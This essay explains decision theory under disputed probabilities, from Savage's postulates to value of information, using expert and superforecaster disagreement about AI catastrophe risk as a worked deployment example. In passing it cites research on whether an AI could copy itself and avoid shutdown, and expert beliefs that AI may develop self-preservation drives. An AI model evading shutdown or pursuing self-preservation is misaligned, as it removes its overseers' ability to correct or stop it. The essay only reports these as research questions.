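# Deciding about catastrophic risks when experts disagree on their probability

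## What does it mean to be uncertain about a probability, and how far do forecasters disagree?

Decision theory studies how a person or an organisation should choose when the results are uncertain. Its standard advice requires a probability for every possible outcome. For many possible catastrophes, nobody can calculate that probability from past cases. No engineered pandemic has killed a tenth of humanity, and nobody has yet lost control of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with consequences on that scale. Estimates from people who study such events can differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

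A government or company that has to act before the disagreement is resolved can average the experts' estimates and treat the result as the probability. The theory of expected utility that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 supports this approach. Alternatively, it can consider the disagreement itself, as well as the average, as a reason for or against acting. The economist Daniel Ellsberg provided support for this second approach in 1961, when he argued that people may reasonably treat a well-founded probability and a shaky one differently. The two approaches often lead to the same choice, but not always.

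### Probability, utility and expected utility

In this debate, a probability is usually a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is that something will happen, expressed as a number between 0% and 100%. In betting terms, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow should consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. People can base a degree of belief on frequencies, as insurers usually do. For an unprecedented event, they have to rely on things like analogies, theories and partial evidence, and they disagree about how much weight to give each.

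A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, according to the decision-maker's values. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An act with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30% chance of an outcome worth −5 has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers this act to any act with a lower expected utility.

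### Two coins at 50%

If a laboratory has tossed a coin a million times and half the tosses came up heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. A person with no reason to favour either side of a bent coin that nobody has tossed will probably also say 50%, despite knowing far less about that coin. The difference in knowledge matters for the second toss, because the result of the first should change the person's estimate much more for the bent coin than for the tested one.

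Suppose the person is sure that the bent coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. Each figure is a candidate for the first-order probability, the probability of the event itself. Not knowing which candidate is right is second-order uncertainty. The expected probability is the average of the candidates, weighted by how credible the person finds each one. Here it is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, the same as for the tested coin. The chance of two heads in a row, however, is 25% for the tested coin and 34% for the bent one (half of 0.8 × 0.8 plus half of 0.2 × 0.2). If the first toss of the bent coin lands heads, the person should put 80% on the heads-heavy candidate and raise the probability of a second head to 68%. For the tested coin, that probability stays at 50%, because one more toss adds almost nothing to the evidence from a million.

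In this example the person had weights for the candidate probabilities. If a factory made equal numbers of both kinds of coin and mixed them in one bin, those weights would be as solid as any frequency. Economists call this risk, because the decision-maker knows the probabilities. If the coin is a bent one from a stranger's pocket, the person has no comparable basis for the even split, or for treating 80% and 20% as the only candidates. Ellsberg called this condition ambiguity, meaning that information is too scanty, unreliable or conflicting to support confidence in any one probability. Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes resemble the stranger's coin, because serious people support different probabilities and no records would settle how much weight to give each one.

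### How far forecasters disagree about AI

Much of the best evidence on such disagreement concerns AI, and some of it comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on various dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

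The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people in the spring of 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, whom staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

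All participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below one trillion dollars a year or the population stays below one million. Over two months of argument, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, still more than 160 times the sceptics' figure. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to the danger from policymakers and the public.

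Misunderstanding explains little of this disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Events in the next few years will not do much to close the gap either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. The best one they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also gave more credit to theoretical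 arguments with many steps.

Informed people can look at the same evidence for weeks and remain two orders of magnitude apart, in this case at 0.12% and 20%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, these figures don't give the range of expert opinion, let alone how common each view is.

### What the other surveys asked

Larger surveys have worded the question differently. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts gathered answers for the next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. *Nem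 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the results from 1,580 respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the institute asked the panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe on the scale used in the tournament, under two scenarios for the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

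Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk and ran for three rounds in late 2025. For each kind of risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

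| Forecasts | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | AI causes extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | by 2100 | sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% (medians) |
| Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none stated | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts' following round, in Portfolio | the same | none stated | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
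| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | by 2100 | experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues | dangerous AI capabilities lead to over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | five years, to 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Part of the spread in the last column comes from differences in the second and third. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes further precautions. The tournament's forecasts for 2030 were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%, partly because a catastrophe there had to kill about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues counted one million deaths, or a large enough financial loss with no deaths. They also warn against reading the 18 figures as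 a forecast that at least one of the catastrophes will happen, since nobody asked the experts for that probability.

When the threshold for harm drops further, superforecasters can give higher probabilities than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. So the superforecasters' low figures for existential catastrophe do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The two groups disagree about how likely the harm is to grow until it affects all of humanity.

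Because the AI Impacts question includes "disempowerment", a researcher who expects people to survive in comfort but permanently lose control of their future could give a high probability in that survey. The same researcher could give Rosenberg and colleagues a low one, because their definition of existential catastrophe excludes cases where a large and prosperous population survives. Answers also depend on the period and the range of outcomes. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement about the risk by 2100 is therefore about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant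 expected this in 2045.

The 2026 panel put the probability of the catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A forecaster who accepted both figures and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, with nothing in between, would have an expected probability of 6%. One who accepted both figures but was sure of rapid progress would say 10%. They would disagree about the probability of the catastrophe because they expect different rates of progress, but agree on how dangerous each would be.

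Another pair of questions in AI Impacts' latest survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. Researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. Portfolio notes that the people who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between answers to two questions that sound nearly the same.

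Still, people who answer the same question also differ widely. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of its question about extinction and disempowerment, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A minority of high answers pulls the mean (18%) well above the median (10%), so anyone who wants a single figure from this survey has to choose between the two.

Estimates also depend on who answers. About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks that people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that a debate audience, asked an adapted version of the question before the event, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. A high figure might be expected from people who chose to attend a debate on the subject. Individual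 estimates vary even more. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

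Field surveyed 111 AI experts and did not collect probabilities of catastrophe, but the answers are relevant to how people arrive at them. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and the ratings clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it will have no goals of its own, that its users can always switch it off, and that the dangers are exaggerated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect drives toward self-preservation and to want slower development. Reading a short passage on AI safety barely changed either group's views. Field suggests that sceptics' lack of familiarity with the safety literature may explain their scepticism. However, the correlations are weak (−0.23 in one case), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to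 read that literature. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so some people must hold both views, which are compatible.

More forecasts do not always provide more evidence, because forecasts may not be independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in the title matches the researchers' latest median answer, but Kauk notes that the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert polls. Human experts also read one another's forecasts, so the number of experts who agree may also overstate the evidence.

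### A running example: whether to deploy

Suppose a company has built an advanced AI system and must decide whether to deploy it. Not deploying has a utility of 0, a safe deployment +1 and a catastrophic one −19. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected utility of deploying is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−19) = 1 − 20p.

This equals 0, the expected utility of not deploying, when p is 1/20, so the break-even probability is 5%. Deploying has higher expected utility than not deploying if p is below 5%, and lower if p is above it.

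Suppose the company's advisers offer two rival figures for p, 0.12% and 20%, and the company gives the lower one 90% of the weight and the higher one 10%. The expected utility of deploying is 0.976 if 0.12% is right and −3 if 20% is right. The break-even probability lies between the two figures, so whether the company does better by deploying depends on which one is right.

The rival figures are the medians from the adversarial collaboration, used here because they are real forecasts by people who had debated the question thoroughly. They cover everything AI might do to humanity up to 2100, so the risk from any one deployment could be far smaller. The 90% and 10% weights and the utilities are assumptions made for the arithmetic.

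For a gain of G and a loss of L, the break-even probability is G / (G + L), so a larger loss lowers it. A company that valued the catastrophe at −999 instead of −19 would have a break-even probability of 0.1%. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would then be too high to justify deployment, and the advisers' disagreement would no longer affect this choice. Some of the sceptics reasoned similarly. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

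With the loss at −19, the expected probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.108%. That is below the break-even point of 5%, and deploying has an expected utility of about 0.58. If the company gave the 20% forecast more than about 24.5% of the weight, the expected probability would exceed 5% and the calculation would favour not deploying.

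## Why might the expected probability be all that a decision needs?

The company in the running example weighted each forecast and took the average, which gave 2.108%. One objection is that nobody has grounds for such weights, since no record shows how often either kind of forecaster has been right about the collapse of civilisation. Another, which applies even if the weights are accepted, is that the average conceals how far apart the forecasts are. Savage's theory supports a reply to both objections. If the company's preferences are consistent in certain respects, it already has a probability for the catastrophe, even if it has never written one down, and for a single choice it needs no other information about how likely the catastrophe is.

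### What Savage proved

Probability here again means a degree of belief, which can differ between people. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that people bet on single events, such as Donald Trump's re-election in 2024, although many textbooks define probability only as a long-run frequency.

Savage (1972), in a revised edition of his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, started from choices. He defined a state of the world as a description of everything relevant that the decision-maker is uncertain about. A consequence is anything that may happen to the decision-maker, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first means an extra saucer to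 wash in either state but never ruins the other five eggs. The company's choice has the same form. The acts are deploying and not deploying, and the states are safe and catastrophic.

Savage stated seven postulates about preferences between acts, none of which mentions a numerical probability or a utility. He proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all seven, exactly one assignment of probabilities to events, together with a scale of utilities, matches those preferences, meaning that the person prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Mathematicians call this a representation theorem because it shows that numbers can represent the preferences. The person doesn't have to calculate anything or even have heard of probability.

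A person's probability for an event can be found by comparing bets. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, suggests asking someone whether they would rather bet on a party winning the next election or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red. If they are indifferent, their probability that the party will win is 70%. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but Savage thought that asking what one would choose in an imagined situation was enough for checking one's own consistency.

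The theorem does not determine which probability a person should have. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics, who gave a probability of 0.12%, and the concerned participants, who gave 20%, could all have satisfied every postulate. Savage accepted this. He thought a large body of evidence would usually bring people's opinions close together, but he did not expect honest people who communicate freely to agree about everything.

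### What the postulates rule out

The first postulate, P1, requires a complete and consistent ordering of acts. Given any two acts, a person must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. A board therefore violates P1 if it considers the experts too divided for it to compare deploying with not deploying, even though in practice it will do one or the other. P1 also requires anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. This rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

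Being unable to compare two acts is different from being indifferent between them. Savage suggested testing for indifference by adding a small bonus to one act. A person who was indifferent will now choose that act, but someone who finds the two incomparable may well remain stuck. Savage considered allowing for incomparable acts by leaving some pairs unranked. He guessed that this would greatly weaken the theory without making it much more realistic, but admitted that only a serious attempt would show whether he was right.

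Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election will affect its value. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. He therefore decides to buy without knowing who will win. Savage knew of no other principle beyond logic, except perhaps the requirement that preferences be consistently ordered, that people accept so readily as a guide to decisions.

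The postulate P2 expresses this idea without referring to what anyone knows. Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for a product, and would lose the same amount with either design if the government banned the product. According to P2, the size of that loss must not affect which design the company prefers, because the choice of design makes no difference if the ban comes, and the company never suffers the loss if it doesn't. More generally, a change in what two acts have in common must not reverse a person's preference between them. Ellsberg later aimed his best-known example at this postulate.

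In the running example, the businessman's reasoning would settle the decision if the catastrophe were much milder. With a loss of 3 instead of 19, deploying would have an expected utility of about 0.995 if the 0.12% forecast is right and 0.2 if the 20% forecast is right. A company that would deploy in either case should not hold back merely because it does not know which forecast is right. With a loss of 19, the two forecasts favor different choices, so the reasoning does not settle the decision. Savage remarked that the businessman's method does so "all too seldom".

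P4 keeps beliefs separate from stakes. Savage imagined a man with a brown egg and a white egg who can win a dollar by naming one that turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. P4 requires him to name the same egg if the prize is a penny. Savage conceded that people might think harder about a dollar than about a penny, and dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

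A company that follows P4 must use the same probability of catastrophe whether the loss is 19 or 999. An adviser who raises an estimate from 2% to 5% because the outcome would be so terrible counts the severity twice, since the utility of −19 already includes it. Savage thought his theory left no role for optimism or pessimism in judging how probable something is.

The other postulates get less attention in this debate, but P6 matters for catastrophes. If a person prefers one act to another, P6 requires that the world can be divided into events so improbable that changing what either act yields in any one of them, even to the worst possible consequence, would not reverse the preference. Savage had in mind events like getting one particular long sequence of heads and tails when tossing a coin. P6 lets him assign precise probabilities to a person's beliefs. It also rules out a catastrophe so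 bad that any chance of it, however tiny, outweighs everything else.

### Why anyone should accept them

Savage knew that people often violate the postulates. He offered them as maxims that a person would want to follow on reflection, and compared them to the rules of logic, which people also break, correcting themselves when someone points out the mistake. He wrote that he used the postulates mainly to "police my own decisions for consistency". When he caught himself with circular preferences, he felt as uncomfortable as when he caught himself in a contradiction, and after reconsidering, he found that he no longer held at least one of them.

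This defence depends on the reader having a similar experience. Savage imagined someone who makes few logical mistakes but knowingly violates the postulates, because following their own taste seems more sensible to them than following someone else's theory. He admitted that he did not see how to refute such a person and could only describe his own reaction. The philosopher John Broome takes a similar position in *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013). He knows of no sound way to justify expected utility theory except to defend its axioms one at a time. He grants that there are genuine reasons to doubt the theory, but considers it closer to the truth than its rivals.

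### How two forecasts become one number

For a company that does accept the postulates, a single choice depends on the expected probability of catastrophe and not on the spread between the forecasts. The company doesn't know which forecast is right or whether deployment would cause a catastrophe, so there are four possible states. With 90% of the weight on the 0.12% forecast and 10% on the 20% forecast, their probabilities are as follows.

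| State | Probability | Utility of deploying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% is right, no catastrophe | 0.9 × 99.88% = 89.892% | +1 |
| 0.12% is right, catastrophe | 0.9 × 0.12% = 0.108% | −19 |
| 20% is right, no catastrophe | 0.1 × 80% = 8% | +1 |
| 20% is right, catastrophe | 0.1 × 20% = 2% | −19 |

The utilities depend only on whether the catastrophe happens. A catastrophe would be just as bad if the sceptics had been right to think it improbable. The company can therefore merge the two catastrophic states into one with a probability of 2.108%, and the two safe states into one with a probability of 97.892%.

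The same result follows for any number of forecasts. If the candidate probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the expected utility of deploying is 1 − 20pᵢ when candidate pᵢ is right. The average over all the candidates is

Σ wᵢ(1 − 20pᵢ) = 1 − 20 Σ wᵢpᵢ = 1 − 20p̄,

where p̄ is the expected probability. In the running example, averaging the two expected utilities gives 0.9 × 0.976 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5784, and inserting the expected probability gives 1 − 20 × 0.02108 = 0.5784. The answer would also be 0.5784 if every adviser said 2.108%, or if half the weight were on 0% and half on 4.216%.

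The spread of the candidate probabilities does not affect expected utility, because expected utility is linear in the probability of catastrophe. Each extra percentage point lowers it by 0.2 units, whether the starting point is 1% or 19%, so the losses from candidates above the average exactly offset the gains from those below it. This is still true under ordinary risk aversion. A company that especially wants to avoid terrible outcomes can assign the catastrophe a lower utility, which makes the slope steeper, but the relationship is still linear.

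By multiplying the two probabilities, the calculation treats the company's doubt about the forecasts and its doubt about the catastrophe as the same kind of thing. Savage justified this by proving that anyone who satisfies his postulates must be indifferent between two acts that yield the same consequences with the same probabilities, whatever events those probabilities belong to. For such a person, a lottery whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries is worth as much as a single lottery with the same overall odds. Likewise, a disputed 2.108% must count for as much as a 2.108% on which everyone agrees.

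A company still has to decide how much weight each forecast deserves, because it should no longer deploy once the 20% forecast has more than about 24.5% of the weight. If it cannot decide whether the concerned forecasters deserve 5% or 15%, it should deploy either way. But if it cannot decide between 15% and 35%, the choice depends on the weight, so it has to settle on a figure.

### Which average, and for which decisions

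Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, reached the same conclusion about nuclear power plants. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) describes uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number", the number that a person would adopt as the probability if they knew it. To be logically consistent, the person must use the mean of that number's possible values for a single occurrence and for any decision made without further information. Howard rejects others' suggestion to use the median.

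Using the median instead of the mean can change the decision. In the running example, the median candidate is 0.12%, because that forecast has 90% of the weight. Suppose the catastrophe had a utility of −99 instead of −19, so that the break-even probability was 1%. A company that used the median would value deployment at +0.88 and deploy. With the mean of 2.108%, the value is −1.108, so the company should not deploy. The median does not depend on how high the higher forecast is, and would still be 0.12% if the concerned forecasters said 90%.

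The company need not adopt the mean answer from a survey as its expected probability. The mean gives every respondent equal weight, so it matches the company's expected probability only if the company finds them all equally credible or happens to reach the same figure in another way.

Baron also concludes that the mean of the candidate probabilities determines the choice, except when the consequences depend on the probability estimate itself. In his example, a rule forbids building a bridge whose chance of collapse within 100 years exceeds 2%. If the bridge falls after 50 years and an investigator finds that full information would have put the probability at 3%, the builder is legally responsible. The builder therefore has reason to care about the chance that full information would put the probability above 2%, as well as about the mean. An AI company would be in the same position if its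 liability depended on whether investigators later judged that the risk had exceeded a limit. Howard's result also applies only to a single occurrence and a decision made without further information, because the spread of the candidate probabilities can matter when exposure is repeated or the decision-maker can learn before choosing.

### Can a probability have a probability?

Savage took his view of probability as degree of belief mainly from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. People do not normally wonder what their own degree of belief is, so on this view "the unknown probability of heads" seems to refer to nothing. De Finetti showed how to translate the phrase into a statement about degrees of belief. Suppose a person thinks the order of a series of tosses is irrelevant, so that any two sequences with the same number of heads are equally probable. De Finetti proved that this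 person's beliefs are exactly those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and spreads credence over its possible values. Saying "I don't know the chance of heads, but I'm sure that it is at most one half" then means, among other things, that the probability of ten heads in a row is at most 1 in 1,024. Savage accepted such statements as convenient abbreviations.

The translation needs a long series of similar events, which human extinction cannot provide. But the company can avoid unknown probabilities by assigning its weights to claims about the world. For example, someone who averages the 2026 panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress assigns probabilities to the pace of progress, a fact that people will one day observe, and not to other probabilities. The same approach might work for disputes about whether advanced AI would develop goals of its own.

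Savage also considered whether second-order probabilities could capture the feeling that some estimates are firmer than others. The mathematician Max Woodbury had pointed out a difficulty to him. If a person is unsure of an event's probability and assigns probabilities to its possible values, they can average those values, weighted by their probabilities, and use the result wherever they would have used a single probability, even where the second-order probabilities were supposed to limit its role.

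Doubts about the weights also have no obvious end. The company might think that 70% and 30% are as reasonable as 90% and 10%. The expected probability of catastrophe is 2.108% with the 90/10 weights, which is below the break-even point, and 6.084% with the 70/30 weights, which is above it. If the company considers both pairs equally credible, the expected probability is 4.096% and it should still deploy, though by a narrower margin than with the 90/10 weights. It could then doubt the equal split, and then the weights that express this further doubt. Savage found it hard to say what such an endless hierarchy would mean. Even if someone accepted it, he added, the successive averages should approach some limit, which would again serve as an ordinary probability. He referred readers to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had argued in favour of such hierarchies.

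These arguments are strong against people who assign weights to the candidate probabilities but still want the spread to affect a single choice. They are weaker against someone who refuses to give any weights. To show that this person is mistaken, Savage has to rely on his postulates, especially P1 and P2.

### An unlikely disaster can decide the choice

Broome shows that acting on the expected probability can justify precautions against remote dangers. A house will probably never catch fire, but buying an extinguisher can still be right because a fire would be so destructive. The decision depends on the probability multiplied by the harm, so a very large harm can outweigh a small probability.

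Broome criticised climate scientists for concentrating on the most likely outcomes. In 2013, he had estimates of how far the Earth would eventually warm if the concentration of greenhouse gases doubled. The most likely values were usually between 1°C and 3°C, but more than half of the published distributions put the probability of warming above 6.7°C at more than 5%. Broome thought that much warming could cause the human population to collapse. A government that planned only for the most likely temperature would ignore this possibility.

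In the running example, the minority forecast of 20% has a similar influence. It has a tenth of the weight but contributes 2 of the 2.108 percentage points, or about 95% of the expected probability. With the loss at 99, giving the concerned forecasters about 4.4% of the weight would be enough to rule out deployment. A company may therefore have to forgo deployment even if it thinks the sceptics are almost certainly right.

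However, a small chance of disaster does not always outweigh more likely harms. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions of people amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths, which is roughly the number that Broome expected from the likely course of climate change. He thought that the catastrophe would clearly dominate only if it is bad that future people never come to exist. By his conservative estimate, extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of lives, but many people feel that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. The economist Martin Weitzman had treated the badness of a climate catastrophe as unlimited, but Broome replied that nothing that happens to a finite species on a finite planet can be infinitely bad. How bad extinction would be is a moral question, and the answer determines whether the company should use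 −19, −99 or some other number in its calculation.

### What Savage could not explain

Savage listed several shortcomings of his own theory. One is that it provides no way to choose which belief to give up when a person discovers an inconsistency. He imagined someone who considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally likely, but also thinks that four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. These beliefs conflict, because 6 of the 32 results contain at least four heads and 8 begin with two heads. Savage expected most people to keep the first belief, which they feel surer of, and drop the second. He complained that neither his theory nor any other device he knew of could make the distinction between "sure" and "unsure" probabilities less vague.

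A person can also be quite sure that the probability of heads on the first toss is 50% without thinking that the coin is fair. They might be convinced that it is a trick coin that always lands the same way, but have no idea which way. As with the bent coin, the difference between this coin and a fair one affects only what they expect after seeing the first toss.

Savage also saw a difficulty with precision. His postulates imply that a person can work out their probability that the next president will be a Democrat to as many decimal places as they like, which nobody can do. Physical theories are inexact too, but he did not think this excused his own theory, because it is a code of consistency for the person using it and does not make predictions about the world. He quoted a remark of de Finetti's that part of the remedy is to use the rules of probability to calculate a difficult estimate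 from easier ones. The company can do this by judging the pace of AI progress and the danger at each pace separately, although some of those judgments will be unsure too. In a footnote added in 1972, Savage mentioned another "tempting" way to represent an unsure opinion, which is to replace the single probability with a set of probabilities.

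## When does the spread of forecasts matter to someone who maximises expected utility?

In the running example, the expected probability is enough to determine the best choice because the company deploys only once and learns nothing more before it chooses. In practice, companies release one system after another and test each one first. The spread of forecasts can then change the best choice, even for someone who follows Savage's theory and has no dislike of ambiguity. More generally, according to Ali Mosleh and Vicki Bier, the spread matters if the value of an act is not linear in the unknown probability, or if the decision-maker can learn more about that probability.

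### Ten deployments instead of one

Suppose the company plans ten deployments, all with the same unknown probability of catastrophe, and a single catastrophe would end the programme. If the 0.12% forecast is right, the chance of completing all ten safely is 0.9988¹⁰, or 98.8%. If the 20% forecast is right, it is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. With 90% of the weight on the lower forecast, the overall chance is 0.9 × 98.8% + 0.1 × 10.7% = 90.0%.

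Now suppose that all the advisers agree on 2.108% and that the deployments are independent. The chance of completing all ten is 0.97892¹⁰, or 80.8%. The first deployment is equally dangerous in both cases, but the programme as a whole is safer when the advisers disagree.

The difference comes from what the company learns from earlier deployments. If 2.108% is a known risk, the tenth deployment is as dangerous as the first. But if the forecasts conflict, each safe deployment is evidence for the lower one. After nine safe deployments, the weight on the 20% forecast has fallen from 10% to about 1.5%, and the expected probability of catastrophe on the tenth is 0.42%.

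Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, covers all such cases. If the graph of a function curves upward, the average of the function's values is at least as high as its value at the average. The chance of surviving n deployments, (1 − p)ⁿ, is a straight line in p when n is 1 and curves upward when n is 2 or more. For two deployments it equals 1 − 2p + p², and averaging over the candidates gives

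E[(1 − p)²] = (1 − p̄)² + Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance, the average squared distance of the candidates from their mean p̄. The variance in the running example is about 0.0036, so disagreement raises the chance of surviving two deployments by 0.36 percentage points. By the tenth deployment the gain exceeds nine points.

A gain of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose the company must approve all ten deployments at once, and the programme is worth +3 if they are all safe and −19 if there is a catastrophe. The break-even probability of catastrophe is 3/22, or 13.6%. If the advisers' forecasts conflict, the chance of catastrophe is 10.0% and the programme has an expected utility of 0.80, so the company should go ahead. If they agree on 2.108% per deployment, the chance of catastrophe is 19.2% and the expected utility is −1.22, so the company should cancel.

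Disagreement has the opposite effect when harm requires several failures together. Suppose two safeguards protect a system, either one is enough to prevent disaster, and both have the same unknown probability of failing, again 0.12% or 20%. If each were known to have a 2.108% chance of failing, and they failed independently, both would fail in about 1 case in 2,250. When the forecasts conflict, the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.0012² + 0.1 × 0.2², or about 1 in 250. The backup adds little protection when the company needs it, because if the first safeguard is bad, the second is too.

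### What a first failure reveals

The same arithmetic applies to Howard's analysis of nuclear power plants. He found that the probability of a given number of failures among n similar plants depends on the first n moments of the distribution of the unknown failure probability. The first moment is the mean, the first two together give the variance, and later ones describe the shape in more detail. A forecast for one plant therefore needs only the mean, while a forecast for two also needs the variance.

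One failure should therefore raise the estimated probability of another, as a first head did for the bent coin. In Howard's numerical example, when one plant fails in a group that seemed very safe, the probability that a second will fail increases significantly.

In the running example, suppose the first deployment fails in a way that the company survives. The 20% forecast supplied 2 of the 2.108 percentage points in the overall probability, so after the failure its weight rises to 2/2.108, or about 95%. The probability that the next deployment fails rises from 2.1% to 19%, far above the break-even point. If the risk had been known to be 2.1%, the failure would not have changed it, and the company could reasonably have treated the failure as bad luck.

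### Paying to learn before deploying

The value of information is how much better one can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Suppose the company could use a perfect test to find out which forecast is right. There is a 90% chance that the test would support the 0.12% forecast, in which case the company would deploy, with an expected utility of 0.976. Otherwise it would not deploy and would get 0. Its expected utility with the test is therefore 0.9 × 0.976 = 0.878, compared with 0.578 without it, so the test is worth 0.30.

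Disagreement makes information valuable only if some of the forecasts support a different decision. This test would be worthless if all the advisers agreed on 2.108%, because it would have nothing to settle. It would also be worthless if the rival forecasts were 0.12% and 4%, since both are below the break-even probability of 5% and the company would deploy whatever the result.

Howard proved that learning whether an event will happen is worth at least as much as learning its right probability. Learning whether this deployment would end in catastrophe would be worth 0.40 to the company, because the company would then deploy in 97.892% of cases and gain 1 each time. That figure would be the same if the advisers agreed.

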